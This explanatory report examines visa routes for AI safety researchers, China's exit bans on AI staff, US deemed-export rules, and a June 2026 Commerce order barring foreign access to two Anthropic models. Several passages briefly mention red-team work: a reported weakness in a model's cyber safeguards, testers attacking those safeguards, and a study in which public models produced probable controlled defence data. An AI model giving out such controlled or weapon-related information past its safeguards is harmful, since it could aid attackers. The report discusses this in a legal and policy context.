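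The clearest evidence of demand from people in the United States comes from Canada. In July 2023 it offered open work permits, which allow work for almost any employer, to 10,000 H-1B holders, and it reached its application limit within two days. The response shows demand for a second option, but not how many applicants moved or what they worked on. In its November 2025 budget, the government promised a faster route for H-1B holders and up to C$1.7 billion to recruit more than 1,000 researchers from abroad.

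Canadian security checks can be a serious obstacle for Chinese and Iranian applicants. In December 2023 a federal court upheld officials' refusal of a study permit to Yuekang Li, a Chinese engineering student admitted to a doctoral program at the University of Waterloo. The officials feared that China might recruit Li as a spy. Since 2024 federal agencies have also refused grants for research that advances sensitive technologies, including AI, if anyone on the project has current ties to a listed foreign military or security institution.

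In the European Union, most safety researchers would use either the Blue Card, for graduates with a job offer above a salary threshold, or the researcher permit, which requires a hosting agreement with a research organisation. Governments generally have up to 90 days to decide on an application. Holders can get EU long-term residence after five years, and Germany offers Blue Card holders permanent residence after 27 months, or 21 with better German. Ireland and Denmark don't issue Blue Cards.

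The EU responded to cuts in American science with Choose Europe, a €500 million programme for 2025 to 2027. Its measures included doubling the extra money that a European Research Council grant can provide for a scientist who moves to Europe, to €2 million. Aix-Marseille University in France received 298 applications in the first weeks of its own scheme for about 20 researchers from the United States. The university mainly sought people in fields such as climate, health and the social sciences, so its figures are a poor measure of interest among AI researchers.

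Singapore's standard route is the Employment Pass. The employer applies and usually gets an answer within ten working days. Senior people can apply for the Overseas Networks and Expertise Pass, which lasts five years and lets them work for several organisations. Applicants generally need a salary of S$30,000 a month, or outstanding achievements in a field such as science. A lab's senior staff could meet the salary test, but few people at nonprofits could. The government grants permanent residence at its discretion, with no fixed timetable.

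### China's recruitment programmes

China recruits scientists through state programmes that offer money and, since October 2025, through a new visa. Most public information about one such programme, Qiming, comes from an August 2023 Reuters investigation based on government documents and unnamed sources. Reuters described Qiming as a successor to the Thousand Talents Plan, a recruitment drive that American investigators scrutinised closely. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology oversees Qiming, which focuses on sensitive fields such as semiconductors. Recruits can receive a signing bonus of 3 million to 5 million yuan (about $420,000 to $700,000 at the time) and help with buying a home. The government doesn't publish their names, so outsiders can't tell how many work on AI or AI safety.

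Joining such a programme can rule out federally funded research in America, because a 2022 law bars US agencies from funding people who take part in what the government calls malign foreign talent recruitment programmes. An academic who accepts a Chinese award and later wants a federal grant at Berkeley would have to end the arrangement first.

The K visa is more open. It admits young foreigners with at least a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics from a well-known university, and young people who teach or do research at such institutions. Applicants don't need an employer or an invitation from China. Holders can take part in research exchanges and start businesses, but the decree that created the visa left open whether they may take an ordinary job. It also set no age limit and didn't list the universities that qualify.

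Some of the people China most wants back are no longer Chinese citizens. Song and Guan (2026), writing for the law firm Han Kun, explain that China doesn't recognise dual nationality, and that a citizen who has settled abroad and voluntarily takes another nationality automatically loses Chinese nationality. An AI researcher from Shanghai who became a US citizen therefore returns as a foreigner and needs a visa for a long stay.

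### How the destinations compare

| Destination and route | Sponsor needed | Security screening | Time to decision | Path to settlement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, Global Talent | No, but usually an endorsement | Visa checks; universities may ask for ATAS | About 11 weeks from abroad | 3 or 5 years |
| Canada, Global Talent Stream | Employer | Immigration checks; separate limits on grants | Target of about 4 weeks | Usually through Express Entry |
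| European Union, Blue Card | Employer | National checks | Up to 90 days | 5 years, sooner in some countries |
| Singapore, Expertise Pass | No | Criteria not public | Usually 1 to 2 months | Discretionary |
| China, K visa | No | Criteria not public | No standard time | None in the decree |

None of these governments appears to publish a count of AI safety researchers by visa. Britain issues a few thousand Global Talent visas a year, but the total includes musicians and biologists. Canada groups alignment researchers with software engineers and data scientists in its figures. Employers could supply better numbers, but the main safety organisations don't report the immigration status of their staff. The available data therefore cannot show whether the schemes of 2025 and 2026 have moved many safety researchers out of the United States.

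### China's official exit rules

Since 2013, China's Exit and Entry Administration Law has allowed central government departments to bar citizens from leaving if their departure may endanger national security or interests. On 31 July 2026 the State Council, China's cabinet, announced a regulation that applies this power to technology. It took effect on 15 September.

Article 4 of the regulation lets the commerce ministry or another central department forbid citizens to leave China if they break rules on export control, trade in technology or related matters and the violation may endanger the country's industrial or technological security. Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026) reproduces the text with a translation. The official English announcement, Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026), omits this provision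 and mentions only refining "restrictive measures".

The technology ban has no fixed length, although the same article sets a range of six months to three years for bans on people punished for illegal border crossings or found to have endangered national security while abroad. The department normally has to give the person written reasons and explain how to challenge the decision. Article 6 lets it skip this if notice might affect national security or a criminal investigation, so some people may learn of a ban only at the airport.

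Lawyers and trade specialists disagree about how far the new power reaches. Song and Guan argue that officials must identify a violation and can't bar people merely because of their occupation or employer. The Japanese trade-security organisation CISTEC concludes in *出入国管理に関する国務院の規定* (2026) that Article 4 gives a clear legal basis for bans wherever national security may be at risk, even if nobody has broken an export-control rule. The wording of the technology provision favours Song and Guan, but their reading offers limited protection because the 2013 law already contains the broader power.

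In September, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, tried to calm public worries by saying that the measures were for people involved in illegal cross-border activity, not ordinary travellers, according to ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026). AI staff may still find it hard to know what is illegal. Song and Guan tell companies to consider whether cloud storage, remote access or even a conversation could count as a transfer of controlled technology. They also recommend a legal review before an employee joins a foreign competitor. This advice would cover a safety researcher leaving Alibaba for a lab in London.

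### Reported limits on AI company staff

Press reports, nearly all based on unnamed sources, describe wider restrictions than the published rules do. In early March 2025, The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese officials had warned leading AI founders and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, but had not banned them from going.

Later that month, The Information's *DeepSeek, a National Treasure in China, is Now Being Closely Guarded* (2025) reported that executives at DeepSeek, the Chinese lab whose R1 model had become famous two months earlier, had barred some research staff from travelling abroad freely. It cited three people familiar with the company. NDTV's summary of the report added that High-Flyer, the hedge fund that owns DeepSeek, was holding key employees' passports. The Decoder cautioned that nobody had confirmed whether the company or the government ordered the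 limits, or how many of DeepSeek's roughly 130 staff they affected.

The government's role is clearer in reports from 2026. Bloomberg's *China said to expand travel curbs to top AI talent*, published on 26 May, reports that government agencies were requiring selected people at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, to get approval before travelling abroad. Some engineers previously had to report their trips but did not necessarily need permission. Officials chose people, including founders, researchers and executives, for their importance to the country, regardless of rank. Bloomberg's sources didn't know how widely the limits would apply. The industry ministry, Alibaba and DeepSeek did not respond to Bloomberg's questions.

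Bloomberg reported on 28 September that the authorities had extended the approval requirement to the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives, even for short trips. According to *怕都跑去美國*, a Taiwanese summary by 黃 (2026), officials planned to add more people over time, but it was unclear whether the rule covered the families of everyone under restriction. The summary also says that people on the list can still go abroad if the authorities agree.

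The legal basis for this approval system is unclear. According to Song and Guan, the July regulation didn't create a new system of exit approvals, and its technology ban requires a violation, while the people in Bloomberg's reports needed permission because their work mattered. The government may be relying on the 2013 law, unpublished instructions or pressure through employers. Passport collection is a separate practice. State-owned companies commonly hold senior executives' passports, but the High-Flyer report appears to be the only detailed account of it at a private AI company. An employee without a passport can't fly abroad, even if no official has issued a ban.

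The best-documented exit bans on AI company leaders concern Manus, a start-up that builds AI agents. Manus moved its office from Beijing to Singapore in 2025, and Meta agreed to buy it that December for $2 billion. In March 2026 China's economic planning agency summoned the chief executive, Xiao Hong, and the chief scientist, Ji Yichao, to Beijing. Bloomberg's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that officials questioned them about foreign-investment rules and then told them they could not leave the country. They could still travel within China, according to The Standard's *China bars Manus co founders from leaving country amid Meta deal review*. China blocked the sale in April. Fortune (2026) notes that Beijing routinely stops people from leaving while it considers an investigation, so the bans don't show that the government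 treats every AI researcher this way.

Xiao and Ji already lived in Singapore when the agency called them in, so moving abroad had not put them out of its reach. A Chinese safety researcher in London who goes home to visit family, or accepts a Qiming award, takes some of the same risk. The risk is probably small for a doctoral student who studies public models, and larger for someone who knows how a leading Chinese company trains its models. Bloomberg suggests that ambitious engineers may now have to decide early in their careers whether to stay in China or leave.

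None of the reports identifies an alignment researcher among the people under restriction, and there is no official count of those people. Article 4 applies only to citizens, so it does not cover researchers who have given up Chinese nationality. They could still face exit bans because, as CISTEC points out, the 2013 law also lets the authorities stop foreigners who are suspects in a criminal case from leaving, and a breach of export controls could lead to such a case.

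## How showing technology to a foreign colleague becomes an export

The American deemed-export rule applies when someone shares controlled knowledge with a foreign colleague, whereas China's exit rules restrict people because of what they know. If an engineer in San Francisco explains a controlled manufacturing process to a Chinese citizen at the next desk, the employer generally needs the same licence it would need to email the explanation to Beijing.

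### What counts as technology and release

The rule is part of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) and covers the release of "technology" and source code, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 734*.

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Management Alert* (2023) defines technology as the information needed to develop, make, operate or repair a product. The product itself doesn't count as technology. The University of Pittsburgh's *EXPORT (EAR 734.2(B)(1) AND ITAR 120.17)* distinguishes operating a controlled item from gaining access to the technology behind it, so a foreign researcher in California can run experiments on export-controlled chips without a licence.

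Source code is the version of a program that people write and read. The rule leaves out object code, the compiled version that a computer runs. Model weights don't clearly fit the definition of technology or source code, since they are neither instructions for making something nor a program people can read. When BIS first wrote a control for weights, in January 2025, it classed them as technology.

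Release happens when a foreign person inspects something in a way that reveals the technology, or when people exchange the technology in speech or writing. A code review or a conversation over lunch can count. Giving a colleague a password also needs permission if the giver knows that it will lead to an unauthorised release. On this wording, having an account that can open a restricted folder isn't a release until the holder looks inside, but an employer that relies on this will need access logs to prove that the holder didn't look.

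Many releases need no licence. The employer has to apply for one only if the technology is controlled and sending it to the person's home country would require a licence. BIS names controlled items in the Commerce Control List. Anything else under the EAR is labelled EAR99 and seldom needs a licence.

In October 2022 the government restricted exports to China of advanced chips and the technology for making them, but eCFR's *§ 742.6 Regional stability* exempts deemed exports from these licence requirements. A Chinese engineer in Texas can therefore work on a chip that the employer would need a licence to ship to Shanghai.

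BIS officials told government auditors that access to foreign talent outweighed the security risk. Most of the public comments BIS requested supported the exemption and warned that licences would hamper recruitment and force out experienced staff, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *BIS' Export License Approval Process Reduces Risk of Threats from China's Military-Civilian* (2024). The auditors accepted the choice but objected that BIS relied on companies' internal controls without checking whether they worked. BIS at first declined to write a plan for managing the risk, but in August 2024 it agreed to act and said it would do more to educate companies.

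Later exemptions have been narrower. For some quantum-computing and advanced transistor technology, BIS exempts most foreign employees but not citizens of China and certain other countries. It made separate arrangements for people already in their jobs on 6 September 2024.

### Which nationality counts

The EAR treat a release as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. The ITAR, the State Department's stricter rules for defence articles and technical data, treat it as an export to every country where the person has ever held citizenship or currently holds permanent residency. The two tests can produce very different results for someone who has emigrated twice.

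| Researcher in the United States | Export under the EAR | Export under the ITAR |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese-born green-card holder | None | None |
| Indian citizen on an H-1B | To India | To India |
| Canadian citizen, formerly Iranian | To Canada | To Canada and Iran |

The green-card holder is not a foreign person under either set of rules, but carrying a file of controlled technology to China would still be an ordinary export. Encrypting the file would often avoid this problem in other countries, because the EAR don't count properly encrypted data as an export, but that provision doesn't cover data intentionally stored in China or other countries under a US arms embargo.

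Whether the employer needs a licence under the EAR to show technology to the Indian citizen depends on the technology. The EAR treats India more favourably than China. One broad class of regional-stability controls requires a licence for most countries but not for India, and the exemption for quantum and transistor technology covers Indian employees. Under the ITAR, the employer would need State Department approval for almost any technical data.

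A researcher who was Iranian before becoming Canadian can see most EAR-controlled technology without a licence, because only the most recent nationality counts under the EAR. Under the ITAR, Iranian nationality still counts even if the researcher has given it up, and the State Department's policy is to refuse exports of defence data to Iran. Most work at frontier labs falls under the EAR, so the ITAR would matter to this researcher mainly on a defence contract or a weapons-related evaluation.

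Frontier labs with offices abroad must also consider deemed reexports. If a lab's London office shows US technology to a Chinese employee, the EAR may treat this as an export from Britain to China. But the foreign office can often avoid needing a licence by screening the employee, getting a non-disclosure agreement and keeping records for at least five years. The office screens for "substantive contacts" with countries under a US arms embargo, such as travelling there regularly or having a home or salary there.

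Under the EAR, nationality alone does not bar such an employee, but having these contacts creates a presumption of risk. The listed contacts include recent contact with nationals of those countries, so the rule, read literally, would cover many people with family in China. Even so, the London office can assess an employee's individual circumstances, while a California office has to start from citizenship for many technologies.

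### Published information and fundamental research

Two provisions exclude most academic safety research from the EAR. The first covers published information, meaning anything available to the public without limits on passing it on. A paper in a library, a talk at an open conference and code on a public website all qualify, though some encryption software and files for making guns do not. Researchers can also send an unpublished manuscript to foreign co-authors, reviewers or conference organisers if they intend to make it public once it is accepted.

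The second provision, the fundamental research exclusion, covers technology that arises from research in science, engineering or mathematics if the researchers intend to publish it, such results are ordinarily published in the field, and the researchers have accepted no restrictions for proprietary or national-security reasons. A Chinese doctoral student at Berkeley can therefore discuss unfinished results with a supervisor before there is a paper.

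Companies can use the exclusion too, provided their researchers are free to publish. Research still qualifies if publication is briefly delayed to protect a patent, or if a sponsor checks that a paper doesn't accidentally reveal secrets the sponsor supplied. If a lab can veto papers for competitive reasons, its unpublished work probably remains subject to the EAR until the lab clears it for release. Researchers who want advice before publishing something hazardous can voluntarily submit it to the US government for review without losing the exclusion.

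The exclusion covers the results of research but not controlled technology used to produce them. Three kinds of safety work show the difference.

Interpretability work on a public model raises no difficulty under the EAR. If a team studies an unreleased model at a frontier lab, the team's published paper is also outside the EAR, but the exclusion for published information doesn't cover the secret model internals that the lab shows the team.

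A lab that keeps a training method secret can't use either provision, but it usually needs no licence anyway, because the Commerce Control List has no general entry for ways of training language models. This could change quickly, because BIS, with the agreement of the Defense and State Departments, can put a technology in a temporary category if it gives the United States a significant military or intelligence advantage.

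**A chemical or biological weapons evaluation** is the most likely of the three to involve controlled technology. The control list covers technology for producing certain pathogens and toxins, and the ITAR cover technical data about chemical and biological weapons. Evaluators usually keep their test questions and expert answers secret to prevent misuse and keep them out of training data. Because the material is secret, it falls outside the fundamental research exclusion, although any facts copied from published papers remain free to share. Reporting only that a model failed the test would normally reveal no controlled technology. An institute that sends detailed answers to a foreign government also has to consider the rules on ordinary exports.

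### The 2025 control on model weights

In the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security created the first export control specifically for model weights. It applied to closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations (individual calculations). ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* explains that the count included operations from the initial training and later stages.

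The control required a licence for every country. BIS would normally approve exports to a group of close allies and refuse them elsewhere. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, were exempt. According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, closed models were also exempt if they were trained with less computing than it would take to match the best open-weight model. The effective threshold would therefore have risen as open models improved.

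A company could also have brought an open model under the control by training it further and keeping the result secret. The extra training had to exceed 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25% of the total, whichever was higher. For an open model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, the company would have had to add more than about 6.7 × 10^25, assuming the total includes the new training. The fine-tuning experiments common in alignment research use far less computation.

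As with chips, the government avoided a general bar on foreign staff. The rule exempted deemed exports to "permanent regular employees" of companies based in the United States or listed allied countries, whatever the employee's nationality. The definition covered people employed for at least a year and long-term contractors who worked full time and exclusively for the company. A Chinese interpretability researcher on a lab's permanent staff would have qualified, but a fellow on a three-month placement would not. Most outside evaluators would also have been excluded because they have other clients. Much independent safety testing relies on short placements and outside evaluators, so the rule would have burdened it more than labs' own research.

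The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal 2025 calls the wider framework "a sprawling, Biden-era regulatory disaster". But the weights control was still in the official text in June 2026, so labs can't treat it as repealed, even though they have been able to disregard it in practice.

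### Remote use of models and chips

Most people use an advanced model through a website or a programming interface, and the weights stay on the company's servers. In three advisory opinions (2009, 2011 and 2014), BIS treated remote use of cloud software as outside export controls if the user received no technology or source code. Cloud companies have relied on these opinions ever since, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). On this view, a foreign employee who only chats with an unreleased model has not received an export.

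The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS power over remote access to controlled items. It was still pending at the end of June 2026. Mayer Brown reads the bill as a sign that Congress thinks BIS lacks the power now. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since legislators sometimes pass bills to remove doubt about a power an agency already has. The Commerce Department took the opposite view in its June 2026 letter to Anthropic, where it treated access to two models as an export.

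On 15 November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released an interim final rule on remote access to advanced chips and servers. The rule aims to stop companies from getting round limits on chip shipments by renting the same chips in a third country, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The rule targets computing power, so the announcement does little to settle whether a conversation with a model is an export. The rule also seems aimed at data centres abroad, so it matters more to a safety group that rents computing for collaborators in China than to a Chinese employee who logs in from San Francisco.

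### Whether a model's outputs can be controlled

Khawam and Schnabel argue in Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* that even if using a model isn't an export, the answer it generates might be. The legal definitions they start from depend on what the information contains, so a design for a missile guidance system is controlled whether an engineer or a model produced it.

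The Law Reform Institute tested whether public models can produce ITAR technical data, working with an expert who had previously analysed ITAR classifications for the State Department. They asked models from four leading US developers plain questions about several categories of defence article, without trying to bypass safeguards. Every model produced information that would probably count as ITAR technical data in at least one category.

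Khawam and Schnabel then argue that the developer is the exporter, at least for a closed model, because it decides who gets access and what safeguards apply. Civil liability for export violations is strict, so a company could be liable even if a user tricked the model. Khawam and Schnabel accept that many answers are exempt because they repeat published information. But a model can combine scattered facts into something nobody has published, and giving the result to one user does not count as publishing it.

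The same reasoning applies inside a lab, where staff often use models that are more capable than the public versions and have fewer safeguards. If a foreign employee gets controlled information from one of these models, the lab may have made a "deemed export" of that information to the employee's country. Khawam and Schnabel suggest that labs keep their foreign staff and manage this risk with technology control plans, which set rules for access and logging.

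The point about content is convincing because neither definition depends on authorship. An engineer who turns ten published papers into a new radar design has created unpublished technology, and it's hard to see why the design should be exempt if a model produces it instead.

The test is weaker evidence. It relied on an expert's judgement that the answers would probably qualify, and nobody built anything to check that they were correct. The institute kept the categories secret to avoid helping people evade the rules, so outsiders can't repeat the work. The test also looked for ITAR data, while most lab work comes under the EAR. Many EAR entries cover only technology "required" for a listed item, meaning the technology specifically responsible for that item's controlled performance. A good general explanation of radar would not meet that standard, but exact design values might.

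BIS assumed in its three opinions that the user receives no technology, so they don't defeat the argument. A harder question is whether anyone "releases" technology when an employee gets it from a model. The EAR require permission for any act that causes a release "to yourself or another person", which could cover an employee who types the prompt. But if a foreign scientist works out a design alone, nobody has released it to them. Prompting a model resembles both asking an informed colleague and doing one's own calculation. Khawam and Schnabel point out that neither BIS nor the State Department has given authoritative guidance.

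The risk is remote for most alignment researchers, since they don't ask models for radar designs or nerve-agent recipes. It is much greater for people who test dangerous capabilities, because their job is to get this kind of information out of a model, often with its safeguards switched off. A lab that accepts the argument has a reason to check the nationalities of that team's members before anyone else's.

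### Applying for a licence for one employee

A lab that wants to show a listed technology to a Chinese citizen on an H-1B first identifies the technology's entry on the control list and checks whether an exemption applies. If none does, the lab applies to BIS for a license, describing the person's background, the job, the technology and the steps it will take to prevent wider access. BIS has extra guidelines for these applications, which are meant to speed up review, according to Diaz Trade Law's *BIS Issues New Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Persons*.

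A licensing officer checks the technology's classification, its intended use and who will receive it. The officer also considers any advice from BIS's enforcement staff and consults other departments where necessary. A senior officer then reviews the decision.

CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process* sets out the deadlines for license applications. BIS has nine days for its first review. If it refers the case to the Defense, Energy or State Department, that department has 30 days to make a recommendation. Disagreements go to an interagency committee and, if necessary, to a more senior one. BIS must decide the case or refer it to the president within 90 days, but time spent waiting for the applicant to answer questions doesn't count.

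The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) processed about 30,500 licence applications of all kinds in 2025, in an average of 62 days. Its *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal 2023 gives 37,943 applications and an average of 38 days. A 43-day government shutdown explains part of the change. Licensing officers also had orders to suspend all processing for a period in early 2025, according to Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, which cites an unnamed source and photographs of an internal document.

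Applications for foreign employees are a small part of these totals, and the 2025 report gives no separate average for them. The latest deemed-export statistics listed by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) cover 2018 to 2022. In 2021 BIS approved 281 deemed-export licences for Chinese citizens, 182 for Iranians and 99 for Indians. No other nationality had more than 32. These figures cover every industry, including chips and biotechnology, so they can't show how many AI researchers needed a licence.

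Approval rates are also hard to interpret. In fiscal 2023 BIS approved 85% of all applications, refused 2% and returned the rest without a decision. But CSET's *BIS Best Data Practices* warns that companies seldom pay for an application they expect to fail. A lab might instead give the project to someone else or hire a candidate who needs no licence, and neither choice would appear in the figures.

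In a July 2026 survey by the US-China Business Council, a trade group that wants faster licensing, seven of the 20 companies that answered a question about procedures reported delays in deemed-export licences (Zheng, 2026, *Stagnated American export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China*). Some described refusals they thought unjustified, difficulty recruiting foreigners and trouble staffing research projects. The sample is too small to give a reliable rate, and the companies came from several industries.

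An employer can put a permanent hire on unrestricted work while it waits for a licence, but the same wait takes up much more of a fellow's three-month placement. If the lab applied on the fellow's first day and BIS took 62 days, the 2025 average, the fellow would have about a month left for the part of the project that needed the licence.

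## The June 2026 order barring foreigners from two Anthropic models

For 18 days in June 2026, Anthropic needed a licence from the Commerce Department before any foreign person could use its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The requirement covered foreigners on Anthropic's own staff. According to the law firm HSF Kramer, the US government had never before used export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier AI models.

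### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 9 June. Mythos 5 is unusually good at finding flaws in software, so Anthropic limited it to selected organisations. Fable 5 is a version for the general public with safeguards that block cybersecurity tasks. A week earlier, the White House had set up a voluntary system for officials to review new models for up to 30 days before release. Anthropic let the government try Fable 5 in advance, and the Commerce Department found no significant problem in its tests, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

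Amazon told officials that its researchers had found a weakness in Fable 5's safeguards, and the officials feared that people could exploit it to prepare cyberattacks with the model. At 1:15 pm on Friday 12 June, they phoned Anthropic and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down. Anthropic asked what the concern was. At 5:21 pm it received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick.

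The order was an is-informed letter, which BIS uses to tell one company that it needs a licence for a named item, without making a general rule. BIS had used such letters in 2025 to limit Nvidia's exports to China, but Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to get an individual licence to export the models to "any destination worldwide" or to release them to any "foreign person", including one inside the United States. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to Bloomberg's report in News Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

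Anthropic had no quick way to check its customers' nationality, so that night it switched off both models for everyone. American customers lost access to models they could still legally use. Anthropic's older models stayed available.

### How the order ended

Anthropic and the government then negotiated almost daily. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to a list of approved American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, to those organisations' foreign employees or to its own foreign employees. Lutnick wrote that appropriate safeguards were in place, but reserved the right to change the list and the licence requirements.

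The second letter left the restrictions on Fable 5 unchanged, so for four days Anthropic's foreign staff could legally use Mythos 5 but not Fable 5, the public version with extra safeguards. That would be strange if officials had mainly worried about what those employees might do with a powerful model. Officials probably dealt with Mythos 5 first because the approved organisations needed it for defence.

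The Commerce Department withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June. The decision followed a review of the security concerns, according to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026). Anthropic had agreed to security commitments in return, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, and began restoring access on 1 July. Few details are public, but Lutnick wrote in the 26 June letter that Anthropic had promised to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases". None of the reported commitments concerns the nationality of Anthropic's staff.

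| Who needed a licence | 12–26 June | 26–30 June | From 30 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's foreign staff, for Mythos 5 | Yes | No | No |
| Anthropic's foreign staff, for Fable 5 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Foreign staff of approved partners, for Mythos 5 | Yes | No | No |
| Other foreign persons, for either model | Yes | Yes | No |
| Citizens and green-card holders in the US | No | No | No |

### Whether green-card holders needed a licence

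Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said that the order applied to any "foreign national". Fortune (2026) took this to include all of the company's non-citizen employees. But in his letter, Lutnick used the export-law term "foreign person", which excludes permanent residents. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, written after Bloomberg published the letter, also reads the term this way. An engineer from Shanghai with a green card could therefore use the models in San Francisco without a licence, while a Canadian colleague on an O-1A visa could not.

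Lutnick required a licence for exports to any destination, so the order, read literally, also covered a US citizen working for Anthropic in London. In his second letter he referred to "foreign national employees", presumably meaning the same people as before, since permanent residents in the United States had never needed a licence.

### The government's case and Anthropic's reply

Administration officials blamed Anthropic for the order. One told Axios that the government had asked the company to hold back the release but had failed to persuade it, and that the models needed to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security systems, perhaps within a few weeks (Axios, *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026). David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the weakness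 or withdraw the model (The State of AI, *The AI Industry's Worst Fear Just Came True at Anthropic*, 2026). Another senior official accused the company of "recklessness" (Lawrence, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, 2026).

Anthropic replied that officials had given it only spoken evidence of a narrow weakness. It had reviewed a demonstration that turned up a few minor, already known software flaws, and found that other public models could discover them too. Before the launch, testers from the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private organisations had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards. None had found a method that worked across a wide range of cyber tasks. Anthropic warned that if the government withdrew every model with a weakness this small, no frontier company could release anything. It also said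 the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in statute.

More than 150 cybersecurity experts signed an open letter asking officials to lift the restrictions. Their view carries some weight because the central question, how much extra help an attacker could get from Fable 5, is technical, but it doesn't settle whether Amodei refused a reasonable request. On 18 June, four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick when officials had first raised their concerns and whether Anthropic had had a chance to fix the problem. In their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), they also requested the technical evaluations behind the decision and asked whether other public models had the same capability. There appears to be no public reply.

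Before the order, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models in fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Some observers therefore suspected the order was retaliation, though its timing also fits the government's account that a warning from Amazon prompted it.

Neither side's account includes any accusation against a foreign employee. Officials first demanded that Anthropic take the models down for everyone, and turned to export law a few hours later. Export law let them act at once, but it restricts what foreigners can receive, so the effect on foreign staff may well have been a by-product of using it.

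### The two legal grounds

Lutnick relied on one provision about new technology and another about foreign military intelligence. Critics questioned whether either could support an order this broad.

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The House members asked whether Lutnick had followed the steps the same section of the Act requires, including consulting other agencies and notifying the public. Mayer Brown notes that technology, in the legal sense, has to be needed for making or using some other item, and that Lutnick didn't name any item that people need Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to make or use. BIS had tried to control model weights before, but it had never treated a finished model as controlled technology.

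The military-intelligence provision of the EAR lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military-intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities give some factual basis for fearing this, but knows of no precedent for extending the provision to every foreigner. Canada is not one of those countries, so to justify requiring a licence for a Canadian engineer in San Francisco, the government would have to show a risk that the engineer would pass the model on. The *Harvard Law Review* essay adds that Lutnick did not identify any military-intelligence use that the models made possible.

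Both grounds also depend on treating access to a model as an export, although BIS had for years told cloud companies that remote use of software was not an export. The essay points out that a Fable 5 user sees only the model's answers, not its weights, source code or design. The government could reply that foreign companies copy models through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. The essay answers that the deemed-export rule leaves out compiled programs, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct source code from them. Distillation seems an even weaker basis for the order, because it produces a new model with similar abilities and doesn't reveal the original's weights.

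Anthropic might also have invoked the exemption for widely distributed software. That argument has a weakness too, because customers had access to Fable 5 but not a copy of it.

The essay makes an exception for Anthropic employees who work directly with the weights, because giving a foreign employee the weights probably does release technology. Interpretability researchers often need this kind of access. The order therefore had a stronger legal basis for keeping a foreign interpretability researcher away from a model's internals than for stopping a customer in Toronto from asking the model a question. Lutnick would still have had to show that one of his two grounds applied.

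### Legion's lawsuit

Anthropic chose to negotiate, but its customer Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, sued the government in Washington on 23 June. Legion asked the court to cancel the order and said it would seek an injunction, according to The Next Web (2026). Legion says in its complaint, quoted in MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), that it had a contractual right to use Fable 5 and had built its platform around the model. It argued that the order went beyond the 2018 act and also claimed protection for "informational materials", which Congress has exempted from the president's emergency economic powers.

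Legion dropped the case once access returned. Its lawyer Diana Shutzer said that until there are clear rules, companies that build on American AI face "the same threat of arbitrary disruption" (Spencer Fane, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*). No court had ruled on the order, so the Commerce Department can still claim the power that Legion disputed. A future lawsuit by a customer might not help lab employees much, because a judge could decide that typing a question to a model isn't an export without deciding whether giving someone the weights is.

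### What happened to foreign staff

There is no public figure for how many Anthropic employees lost legal access. Semafor's *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* says many of the company's employees are foreign nationals, but the labs do not publish how many. It is also unclear whether American staff kept internal access during the shutdown, because Anthropic announced only that it was removing the models for all users.

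The New York Times, as summarised in NDTV's *"What To Believe?" US Order On AI Models Leaves Anthropic Workers Confused*, gives the fullest account of the mood inside the company. Managers gave several explanations for the order. Some employees heard that foreign companies might get hold of the models, and others later heard that someone had found a serious vulnerability. Nearly a week after the order, many still didn't know why the government had acted. One asked colleagues, "Does anyone know what to believe?" The messages NDTV quotes are about clients and the company's survival, and do not describe how anyone's research changed.

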